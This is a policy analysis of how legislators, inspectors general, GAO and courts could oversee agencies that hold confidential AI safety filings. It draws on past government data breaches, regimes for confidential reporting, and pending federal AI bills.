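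But those generalists rely on specialists who can check one another. The United States has two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, whose scientists review each other's work. Banks keep accounts under common rules, outside accountants audit them, and regulators set minimum levels of capital. A legislator can ask whether a bank met the minimum without knowing how to calculate it. No agreed minimum exists for how hard an AI model must be to misuse, and developers and agencies choose many of their own tests. Until common standards exist, an overseer without technical help can find out that an agency tested a model, but can't judge whether the test was any good.

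## Whether wider access causes leaks or discourages reporting

Opponents of special overseers fear that wider access will lead to thefts and leaks and make companies less candid. These concerns involve different factors. Theft depends mainly on where agencies keep the filings and how well they guard them, because a hacker needs only one badly protected computer or stolen password. Leaks depend on the people who have access, and a company's candour depends on what it thinks readers might do with its report.

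### Thefts from government agencies

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps personnel records for the US government, disclosed that hackers had taken information about millions of people, 22.1 million in total according to FedScoop's *Audit*. The stolen files included forms on which applicants for security clearances had described their debts, drug use and foreign contacts.

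OPM's own auditors had reported weaknesses in its computer security every year since 2007. Esser (2015), who ran those audits, told a House committee that 11 of the agency's 47 main systems had been operating without a valid authorization, the security assessment that every federal system must pass. Two of the 11 belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The auditors had advised OPM's director to consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but the agency shut down none. OPM also lacked a complete list of its servers and databases, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card. The hackers had used a contractor's login details, which would have been less useful if the applications had also required a card.

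OPM did not improve quickly even after the theft. Its inspector general's office, OPM OIG, found in the next annual audit that OPM had extended all the expired authorizations, which could leave up to 23 systems without a thorough assessment. Although the auditors had been right for years, they could only recommend changes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, lost company secrets in 2016. Companies send it their financial reports through a system called EDGAR, and some had submitted test filings containing earnings they had not yet announced. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, copied these files and passed them to traders, who traded before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Ieremenko never contested the case, and a court entered a default judgment in 2021.

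GAO's *SEC Improved Control of Financial Systems but Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2017), an audit of the SEC's financial systems for the same year, reported that the SEC had fixed 47 of 58 known weaknesses by September 2016. With 15 new ones, 26 remained, including some in how the SEC identified users. GAO did not consider them serious enough to count as a "significant deficiency" in the SEC's financial controls. The traders were still using stolen filings at the time, so an audit can find steady improvement while files are being stolen. The SEC told the public about the theft in September 2017, under a new chairman, Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force.

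The filings most like AI safety reports were in a system run by CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Plants with dangerous chemicals had to send CISA assessments of their security weaknesses and plans for protecting their sites. In January 2024 hackers broke into a device connected to this system, days after CISA ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. CISA (2024) wrote to the companies in June that it had found "no evidence" that anyone had removed data.

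The Department of Homeland Security had given Congress a less comforting account in April, explaining that the system was so old that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA had encrypted the personal data but found copies of the encryption keys in the same system, though it believed that the hackers could not see them. Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, published this notice and complained that CISA had not answered several of his questions. Both accounts could be true, but only legislators learned how little CISA could rule out, and they learned it because federal law requires agencies to notify Congress of major security incidents.

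CISA had assessed the system's security itself before putting it into use, and no inspector general appears to have published an audit of the breach. The system also held much more information than it needed to. Congress let the chemical security programme expire in July 2023, but six months later CISA still had data that companies had submitted since 2007.

No public account traces any of these thefts to an overseer, but hackers attack overseers too. After a breach discovered in 2020, federal courts told lawyers to submit their most sensitive documents on paper or on a portable drive, and hackers attacked the courts' electronic filing system again in 2025. That year, hackers also breached the Congressional Budget Office, which advises legislators on spending. An overseer that takes copies of AI filings gives hackers another place to steal them from. Overseers can avoid this by reading the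 files at the agency, although the CIA's search of Senate staff's files shows that an agency may then watch what they read.

### How a federal security audit works

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. An inspector general can do the evaluation or hire an accounting firm. The council of inspectors general hired one, Brown & Company (2024), to audit its systems.

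Auditors usually select a sample of systems, read the agency's policies, interview staff and test whether the protections work. The tests matter because officials may be wrong about their own systems. OPM told its auditors that it scanned every server for weaknesses each month. Esser testified that some scans had failed because the software lacked the right login credentials, and that OPM had not scanned some servers at all.

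The auditors then rate the agency from one to five, and it normally needs a four to count as effective. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general's office reported that the Chemical Safety Board received a two for 2025. That rating means an agency has written security policies but does not follow them consistently. The office also sent the board an alert about administrators' accounts, the availability of access logs and an inaccurate inventory of equipment. An AI agency with the same problems might be unable to tell who had read a filing.

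A general audit could easily miss AI filings because its sample might not include the system that holds them. An audit of that system should cover at least the following.

| Subject | What auditors should test |
|---|---|
| Who opened each file | Open a test filing and check that the log records it. Repeat this with an administrator's account, since administrators can sometimes avoid or alter logs. |
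| Need-to-know lists | Compare the people who can open filings with those whose current work requires it, and look for anyone who has changed jobs. |
| Encryption | Check that the agency encrypts filings in storage and when it sends them, and find out who can reach the keys. |
| Retention | Look for old filings, including copies in email and backups, and check whether the agency still needs them. |
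| Model access | Match every use of a developer's model to an approved test, and confirm that access ended when the test did. |

The law already requires Cal OES to limit access to internal-use summaries to people who need them, so an auditor there could check the list of people with access against that requirement.

Model access may deserve the most attention. Someone who stole a login for an unreleased model without its usual safeguards could start using the model immediately, whereas a stolen report might only tell them what the model could do. Auditors should rely on the agency's own logs of model access, because in the EU officials may have told the developer to switch off its logging.

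The same audit could also detect neglect. In the case of the unanswered warning, the access log might show that the analyst opened the developer's filing and that the agency's head never opened the memo. This would not prove that the head never read the memo, since an assistant could have printed it. Deleting old filings, as the EU AI Act sometimes requires, could destroy such evidence. However, an agency could delete only the technical details and keep a short record of when the filing arrived, who read it and what they decided.

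As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published audit of the systems where CAISI, Cal OES or the AI Office keeps AI filings. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Department-wide audits don't establish whether the government has protected those details, because a single rating for the Commerce Department reveals very little about CAISI.

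### Whether legislators leak more than officials

Legislators and their staff have leaked. In 1976 someone gave a journalist the House intelligence inquiry's secret report, which the House had voted not to release, and investigators never identified the source. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft of its report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the same committee's former security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

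The largest known leaks came from people who worked for the executive branch. Chelsea Manning was a soldier, Edward Snowden an intelligence contractor and Jack Teixeira a member of the Air National Guard. Senior officials leak too. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior federal officials who responded said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak information to the press.

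This evidence is too weak to show which branch is safer. More than four million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, and only a tiny fraction of them worked for Congress, so the executive branch would produce most leaks even if its staff were individually more careful. The Harvard survey covered officials, not legislators, and its questions were not limited to classified secrets. Investigators also usually fail to find out who was responsible. Intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department from 2005 through 2009, and the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Counting the sources named in newspaper articles would not solve the problem, because people who leak deliberately may describe themselves misleadingly to reporters.

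The better argument for caution is that a legislator who discovered that an agency had ignored a dangerous model would have a strong reason to tell the press, while an official who had ignored it would not. Giving legislators the power to publish a finding of neglect would reduce the temptation to leak.

### Aviation safety reports

Supporters of secrecy often point to aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes in return for confidentiality. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting such reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the next year. It removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an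 unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

Pilots and others filed about 400 reports a month with NASA's aviation safety reporting system at the start and more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s. Some of the growth came from heavier air traffic and easier filing, and the waiver of penalties gives people a self-interested reason to report. Still, publishing the reports plainly did not stop people from filing them. Congress, GAO and inspectors general can read the published reports, but NASA cannot tell them who sent a report once it has returned the sender's details.

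Removing names would protect AI developers much less, because there are so few of them.

Airlines also run programmes in which employees report safety problems to a committee that includes an FAA inspector. The FAA can keep this material from the public if disclosure would discourage reporting. The Transportation Department's inspector general was still able to audit the programmes in 2009, and criticized the FAA for making too little use of what it learned. The pilots' programme at American Airlines had lapsed the year before, but because pilots were worried about their employer rather than auditors. The company and the union could not agree on when a report could lead to discipline.

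### Infrastructure and cyber-threat information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security, such as details of weaknesses in a power grid. The department can't release it under FOIA, and people suing the company generally can't use it as evidence. But the law expressly permits disclosure to Congress, committees with jurisdiction and GAO. It doesn't bar the department's inspector general, who therefore keeps the usual right of access.

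Companies were slow to use the programme. GAO reported in 2006 that the department had received only about 290 submissions and still needed to assure companies that it would protect their information and to specify who could see it. Access for Congress may have discouraged some companies, but they also had doubts about what the department itself would do with the information.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a similar bargain for information about cyberattacks. Its protections include an exemption from FOIA, limits on companies' liability and rules that preserve legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy. The act also requires inspectors general from seven departments and offices to report jointly to Congress every two years, so it combines confidentiality with oversight. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing*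 (2026) found no barriers that had harmed the department's sharing in 2023 and 2024. This is only modest evidence about candour, because the audit mainly examined what the Treasury sent to others.

The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated system had dropped by 93% from 2020 to 2022. One major cause was that a federal agency had stopped contributing. Here too, the contributor was concerned about the security of the system, not about the people auditing it.

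The act's protections have since become unreliable. Congress let the act lapse twice within five months, as CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) noted, and the latest temporary extension runs only until December 11, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies exchange information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants. His members already share regularly, so they are the companies least likely to stop. Even so, losing legal protection against lawsuits and public disclosure should worry a company more than one additional inspector would.

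### Banks and their regulators

Bank supervision is a closer model for compulsory AI filings. Banks must let examiners see their accounts, internal assessments and security weaknesses, and neither the bank nor the regulator may ordinarily publish the examination results. Sharing a legally privileged document with the regulator does not make it available to people suing the bank.

GAO can nevertheless audit bank regulators and read their examination records, though it generally may not identify an open bank in its reports. The law that sets this limit also states that it does not authorize officials to withhold information from a congressional committee entitled to it. If a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must review how the regulator supervised the bank and report within six months. Banks have operated under these GAO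 audits since 1978, but there is no count of confidential reports that could show whether banks became less candid as a result.

In 2025, several large banks restricted what they sent to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, after hackers had read the agency's email. Banking Dive reported that the hackers gained access to more than 100 accounts and about 150,000 emails between May 2023 and February 2025. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, found that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Some banks had learned from the press how serious the breach was.

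The banks were reacting to a theft from the regulator, not to wider access for GAO or Congress. OCC examiners working inside the banks could still see what they needed, so supervision continued. Citigroup did not restrict its sharing, possibly because it was under a special enforcement order or because it had not been emailing classified material.

### When reporting is compulsory

Compulsory reporting makes developers less likely to stay silent, but they can still leave out details, so vague reports become more of a concern. A developer might write in a summary that a model "showed some cyber capability" without giving the number of attempts or the success rate, and the agency might not realize that anything was missing.

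Some evidence that wider access discourages reporting comes from private companies that have suffered cyberattacks. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that companies' lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, because someone suing the company might obtain it. AI developers probably have the same fear. A rule that kept filings out of private lawsuits might encourage more candour than a rule that kept them from auditors, although it could also deprive injured people of evidence.

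An agency can also make vague reports easier to detect by specifying what each one must contain. The European code requires random samples of test results, which leaves a developer less room to choose what to show. Officials who have access to the model can repeat a test and compare the results.

The American federal programme has fewer of these safeguards because developers join it voluntarily. But a company has reasons to stay, such as keeping officials' goodwill after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. It might tolerate an inspector general reading its file if leaving would worsen its relations with the White House.

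No published study compares AI filings before and after an overseer gained access to them. California could conduct one if legislators gave themselves access to the internal-use summaries next year. Auditors could compare the 2026 summaries with later ones from the same developers, counting the tests and unfavourable results in each. They would need to allow for changes in the models, and Cal OES would have to keep the 2026 summaries long enough for the auditors to use them.

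## The access rights and reporting duties an AI oversight law would need

A law that closed the current gaps in oversight would need ten elements. Overseers need prompt notice of serious filings, access to the full text, a log of what the agency did, technical staff with clearances, and answers to their questions. If a court rules in secret, someone has to argue the other side. Employees need safe ways to report, and the public needs some information, even if it comes late. The law would also have to protect overseers from removal and punish officials who misuse filings. Congress has already written most of these rules for other subjects, including military hacking, nuclear plants and tax audits, so drafters have wording they can adapt.

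### Notice, access and a log

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Department to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation." The rule covers operations that target countries or terrorist groups the United States is not openly fighting and that carry a medium or high risk of consequences such as political retaliation. It exempts covert actions, which fall under the National Security Act procedure.

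The 48 hours run from the operation itself, so officials can't delay the notice by delaying a decision. An AI law could similarly start the deadline when the agency receives a filing that the developer has marked as serious under published criteria. This would address neglect, because if the deadline started only when the agency's head judged the filing serious, a head who never judged it would never have to notify anyone. However, committees may receive so many notices that they stop reading them. Developers may also avoid marking filings as serious, so an inspector general would have to check some of the unmarked ones.

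A notice is of little use to an overseer who cannot read the filing. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act names congressional committees and GAO as permitted readers, which is safer than granting access to "all records", a phrase the FBI disputed for six years. An AI law should also name the inspector general and require disclosure on request, whereas SB 53 only permits Cal OES to send incident reports to legislators. Unredacted access lets an overseer detect both neglect and misuse, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the information.

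Drafters could base the access log on the Privacy Act of 1974. When an agency discloses a record about a person to someone outside the agency, the act generally requires it to note the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address, and to keep the note for at least five years. But the act exempts disclosures to the agency's own staff who need the record for their work, and in a case of neglect it matters most which of them read the information. An AI log would have to include these staff, along with each decision and the reasons for it. It would also expose favouritism, for example if an official with no role in a review had opened a company's file. However, officials who don't want to leave a record may use the telephone instead, and the log would itself be a target for theft.

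### Staff, answers and an opposing advocate

The statute that created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board tells executive agencies to cooperate in getting its members and staff clearances quickly. An AI law could add a deadline, such as 60 days, for deciding clearances for the technical staff of committees and GAO. It probably couldn't require approval, because the Supreme Court treated the decision to grant a clearance as a matter for the executive in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). An administration could therefore still reject an expert it disliked. Cleared specialists make it less likely that an overseer will misunderstand a warning, but they are expensive.

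Transportation law has a good model for the duty to answer recommendations. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary must send a formal written reply within 90 days. The reply must state whether the secretary will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none.

An AI agency should have to answer serious filings in the same way, along with questions from its overseers. Ninety days is too long when a dangerous model is already in use, so 30 days for a filing and ten for a question would be more sensible. A fixed deadline would also give a court a specific duty to enforce. Responding would take staff time, and some agencies would send form letters.

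An opposing advocate matters only if the law lets a court rule in secret. In 1996 Congress created a special court to deport suspected foreign terrorists using classified evidence. If the suspect is a permanent resident who can't see the evidence, a lawyer with a clearance may examine it and challenge its accuracy before the judge, but may not reveal it to the suspect. The court did not hear a case in its first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this works, but the wording is stronger than the surveillance court's rules on amici because the lawyer's job is to contest the evidence on someone's behalf. A version for AI oversight would need a technical expert beside the lawyer and a right to appeal. This process would slow urgent cases, so a judge might have to issue a short temporary order first.

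### Channels for employees

The analyst who wrote the ignored memo is the person most likely to know that nobody answered it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already gives an analyst at the Commerce Department some protection. It forbids reprisals against most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". These employees can take classified information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates reprisals. An analyst who gave a confidential filing to a newspaper could lose the protection if a statute banned the disclosure.

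The special counsel has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is probably right, and can then require the agency's head to investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The report goes to the president and Congress. This channel could work for the unanswered warning, but it might take more than three months. The president can also remove the special counsel, as Trump did in February 2025.

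The 1989 act does not cover NSA employees, who have a separate procedure that runs through an inspector general. An employee who wants to approach the intelligence committees directly must first tell the agency's head and follow the head's instructions, which is a poor arrangement when the complaint is about the head. An AI law could let any official who handles filings contact the inspector general and cleared committee staff without first telling the agency's head.

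Company employees know what the developer left out of its filing. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

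The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal AI bills, would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. But the section that creates this channel doesn't stop an employer from firing an employee who uses it. The omission may reflect advocates' priorities as well as the sponsors'. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups listed binding standards and independent audits as their minimum, and put whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserved attention.

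Nuclear law has the best wording to copy because it covers both government agencies and companies. Section 5851 of title 42 protects workers who report safety violations at nuclear plants, and its definition of "employer" includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department. Workers who suffer reprisals have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The drawback of wide protection is that some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and more people will have a lawful reason to handle secrets.

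### Publication, removal and misuse

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. The attorney general could delay disclosure by 30 days if it would endanger national security or public safety, and could extend the delay for limited periods. Publication was therefore the default, and an official had to keep justifying secrecy. An AI law could apply the same default to a quarterly count of serious filings, answers and missed deadlines. The counts would reveal neglect without identifying a model, though with so few developers even a count might help an attacker a little.

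A duty to publish can also help someone establish standing to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they said a statute required an organization to disclose, because being denied it was itself an injury. Later rulings have made such suits harder. A citizen might still be able to sue an agency for failing to publish a required count of warnings, but not to make it respond to one of them.

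The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing an inspector general, and the courts would probably not now accept any stronger protection against removal. The 2022 amendments also restrict putting an inspector general on leave during those 30 days, and require the president to choose any temporary replacement from the staff of inspectors general's offices. An AI law could also require the notice to list every unfinished audit of AI filings, so that Congress would know what the dismissal would interrupt. The drawback of the notice period is that a president might have to keep a bad inspector general for another month.

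Tax law offers a precedent for preventing misuse. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. Offenders face up to five years in prison. A similar AI rule could forbid White House staff from asking an agency to approve or restrict a particular company's model outside the written procedure.

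That would be harder to defend than the tax rule, since a president has legitimate reasons to discuss a model that threatens national security. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the administration would also argue that Congress can't stop the president from directing an agency. The duty to report the request is more likely to survive, and probably more useful. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring any prosecution. Tax law also lets people sue the government when officials unlawfully disclose their returns, and a developer whose filing reached a competitor should have the same right.

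### The three federal bills

As of early December 2026, Congress has three major frontier AI proposals before it. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers over companies in three bills, MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three.

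These powers change what an overseer would need to look for. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a developer waiting for approval has a reason to complain about an agency that does nothing, but a developer using a model only inside the company would still have no such reason. SAFE's evaluators would add many secret reports to the files. Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, while the commerce secretary's power to halt a model would start almost at once. Any checks on the secretary should start on the same day as that power.

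The sponsors have promoted the bills mainly as checks on companies. The press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't describe how Congress, GAO or an inspector general would check the regulator. A press release can omit much of a bill, so SAFE may still include such checks.

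The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require detailed filings from AI developers but give Congress little information about them. The filings would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 4 would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which would include any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. It would also require large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule if the Under Secretary agreed to it.

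| Overseer | What section 4 of the July text provides | What the section does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | An annual report, from January 2028, with anonymized and aggregated information on incidents the Under Secretary has reviewed | The filings, or any account of the internal-use summaries |
| GAO | Nothing specific, so it would rely on its general access right | Notice of filings |
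| Inspector general | Nothing specific, so the Commerce Department's would rely on the Inspector General Act | Notice of filings |
| Courts | Suits against developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and for orders to comply | Suits against the Under Secretary |
| State attorneys general | Copies of incident reports and internal-use summaries, if they opt in | Any record of what the Under Secretary did with them |

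The section makes one important improvement on SB 53 by requiring the Under Secretary to review every report that developers submit through the confidential channels, which appears to include the internal-use summaries. But it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a reply. The bill is also inconsistent about redactions. One clause would have developers send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but two others would give the Under Secretary only the redacted version of a developer's annual compliance audit.

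Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July bill for building a system through which "Congress, courts, and the American people can stay informed", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. This description is reasonable for the published frameworks and audits but too generous for the confidential filings, because section 4 would let a state attorney general read the unanswered warning while Congress would receive nothing about it.

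### The unanswered warning, day by day

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case files its report on day 0 under one of two laws. The first law requires the developer to file and the agency to keep the filing secret, but contains none of the ten elements. Committees and inspectors general keep their general powers under this law, but they don't know there is anything to ask about. The second law contains all ten elements. Under both laws, the agency's head ignores everything.

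| Day | With none of the elements | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files, and only the agency knows. | The developer marks the filing as serious. The portal logs it and sends its number and date to the inspector general. |
| 2 | No one outside the agency learns anything. | The agency notifies the chairs and ranking members of its committees. |
| 5 | The analyst sends the memo to the head. | The analyst does the same, and the log records it. |
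| 12 | The memo waits. | A committee's cleared engineer reads the filing at the agency and asks whether anyone will test the model. |
| 22 | The memo waits. | The answer is due. The committee learns that the head has ignored its question. |
| 30 | The memo waits. | The head's written decision on the filing is due, and none appears. |
| 31 | The memo waits. | The inspector general sees the missed deadline in the log, questions the head's staff and sends the head a seven-day letter. |
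| 38 | The memo waits. | The letter reaches Congress, with the inspector general's account of what happened to the memo. |
| 90 | The public knows nothing. | A published count shows one serious filing without an answer. |
| 365 | The annual report covers only incidents, so it omits the warning. | GAO, in its yearly audit, checks the log against the developer's own records. |

The portal's message on day 0 matters because the agency might fail to send its notice on day 2. If the inspector general had a filing number and the committees had received nothing, one phone call would reveal the omission. The message would contain no technical details, so it would add little risk of a leak.

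The second law would also distinguish innocent reasons for the head's silence from other reasons. A head who thought the safeguards were good enough would have to write that down by day 30, and the engineer could then ask who had tested them. If someone at the White House had asked the head to spare the company, every official who knew of the request would have to report it. The head could still lie or leave things out, but other people would have records that might contradict the head's account.

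A court could step in after day 30, because the head would have missed a specific legal deadline. The law would have to specify who may sue, and state attorneys general are the best candidates. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge a federal agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, although it has since been less receptive to suits by states. Anthropic won its injunction in 17 days. At that pace, a suit filed on day 38 could produce an order around day 55. The judge could order the head to make a decision but couldn't dictate the outcome.

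None of this would help if someone stole the model on day 10, when the committees' leaders would know that a serious filing existed but the engineer would not yet have read it. Congress could shorten the deadlines, at the risk of getting hasty answers.

### What committees cannot order

The Constitution limits how much control an AI oversight law can give Congress over the agency. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by a resolution of its own, as a statute allowed. The Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional because Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the president to change someone's legal rights. A committee has even less authority than a chamber, so an AI law can't require an agency to get a committee's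 approval before it answers a filing or releases a model from restrictions.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) sets a similar limit for GAO. The Court held that Congress can't give the Comptroller General the power to execute a law, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office. GAO could therefore audit an AI agency but not order it to test a model.

The ten elements stay within these limits because they require officials to inform, explain and wait, but let those officials make the decision. In *Chadha*, the Court distinguished the legislative veto from laws that make the executive report a plan and wait before acting on it. Under the Arms Export Control Act, for example, the president must usually give Congress 15 or 30 days' notice of a large arms sale. Congress can block the sale only by passing a law, which the president can veto, as Trump did in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia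 and the United Arab Emirates.

Congress has nevertheless kept writing committee-approval rules into spending laws. Presidents object to them, but agencies often comply to protect their next budget. An AI agency might do the same, which could give committees more influence than the law does. This is a reason to log the committees' requests too, especially if a member whose district includes an AI developer asks the agency to hurry.

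### When everyone assumes that someone else is watching

The other objection is that when five overseers receive a filing, none may check it. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that people may shirk when they know others share the job. Suppose one overseer working alone has a 50% chance of noticing a neglected filing. If three worked just as hard and independently, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 87.5%. If each relied on the others and its own chance fell to 20%, the three together would have only a 49% chance, slightly less than one overseer working alone.

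Congress already divides responsibility this way. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House sent the July FRONTIER Act to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee.

Relying on a single overseer is risky because an administration can remove or mislead one person much more easily than several. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) made this argument for an earlier draft of the bill, explaining that state attorneys general would receive confidential filings so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But the draft made the states' participation optional, so the other states might all expect California to read the filings.

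It is better to give each overseer a different job and a deadline. In the worked case, only the inspector general has to check the log on day 31, while the committees have to read the notices and GAO has to look for filings missing from the log. If the inspector general's post is vacant, the law should assign the day-31 check to a named deputy and require the deputy to confirm to GAO each quarter that the check has been done.
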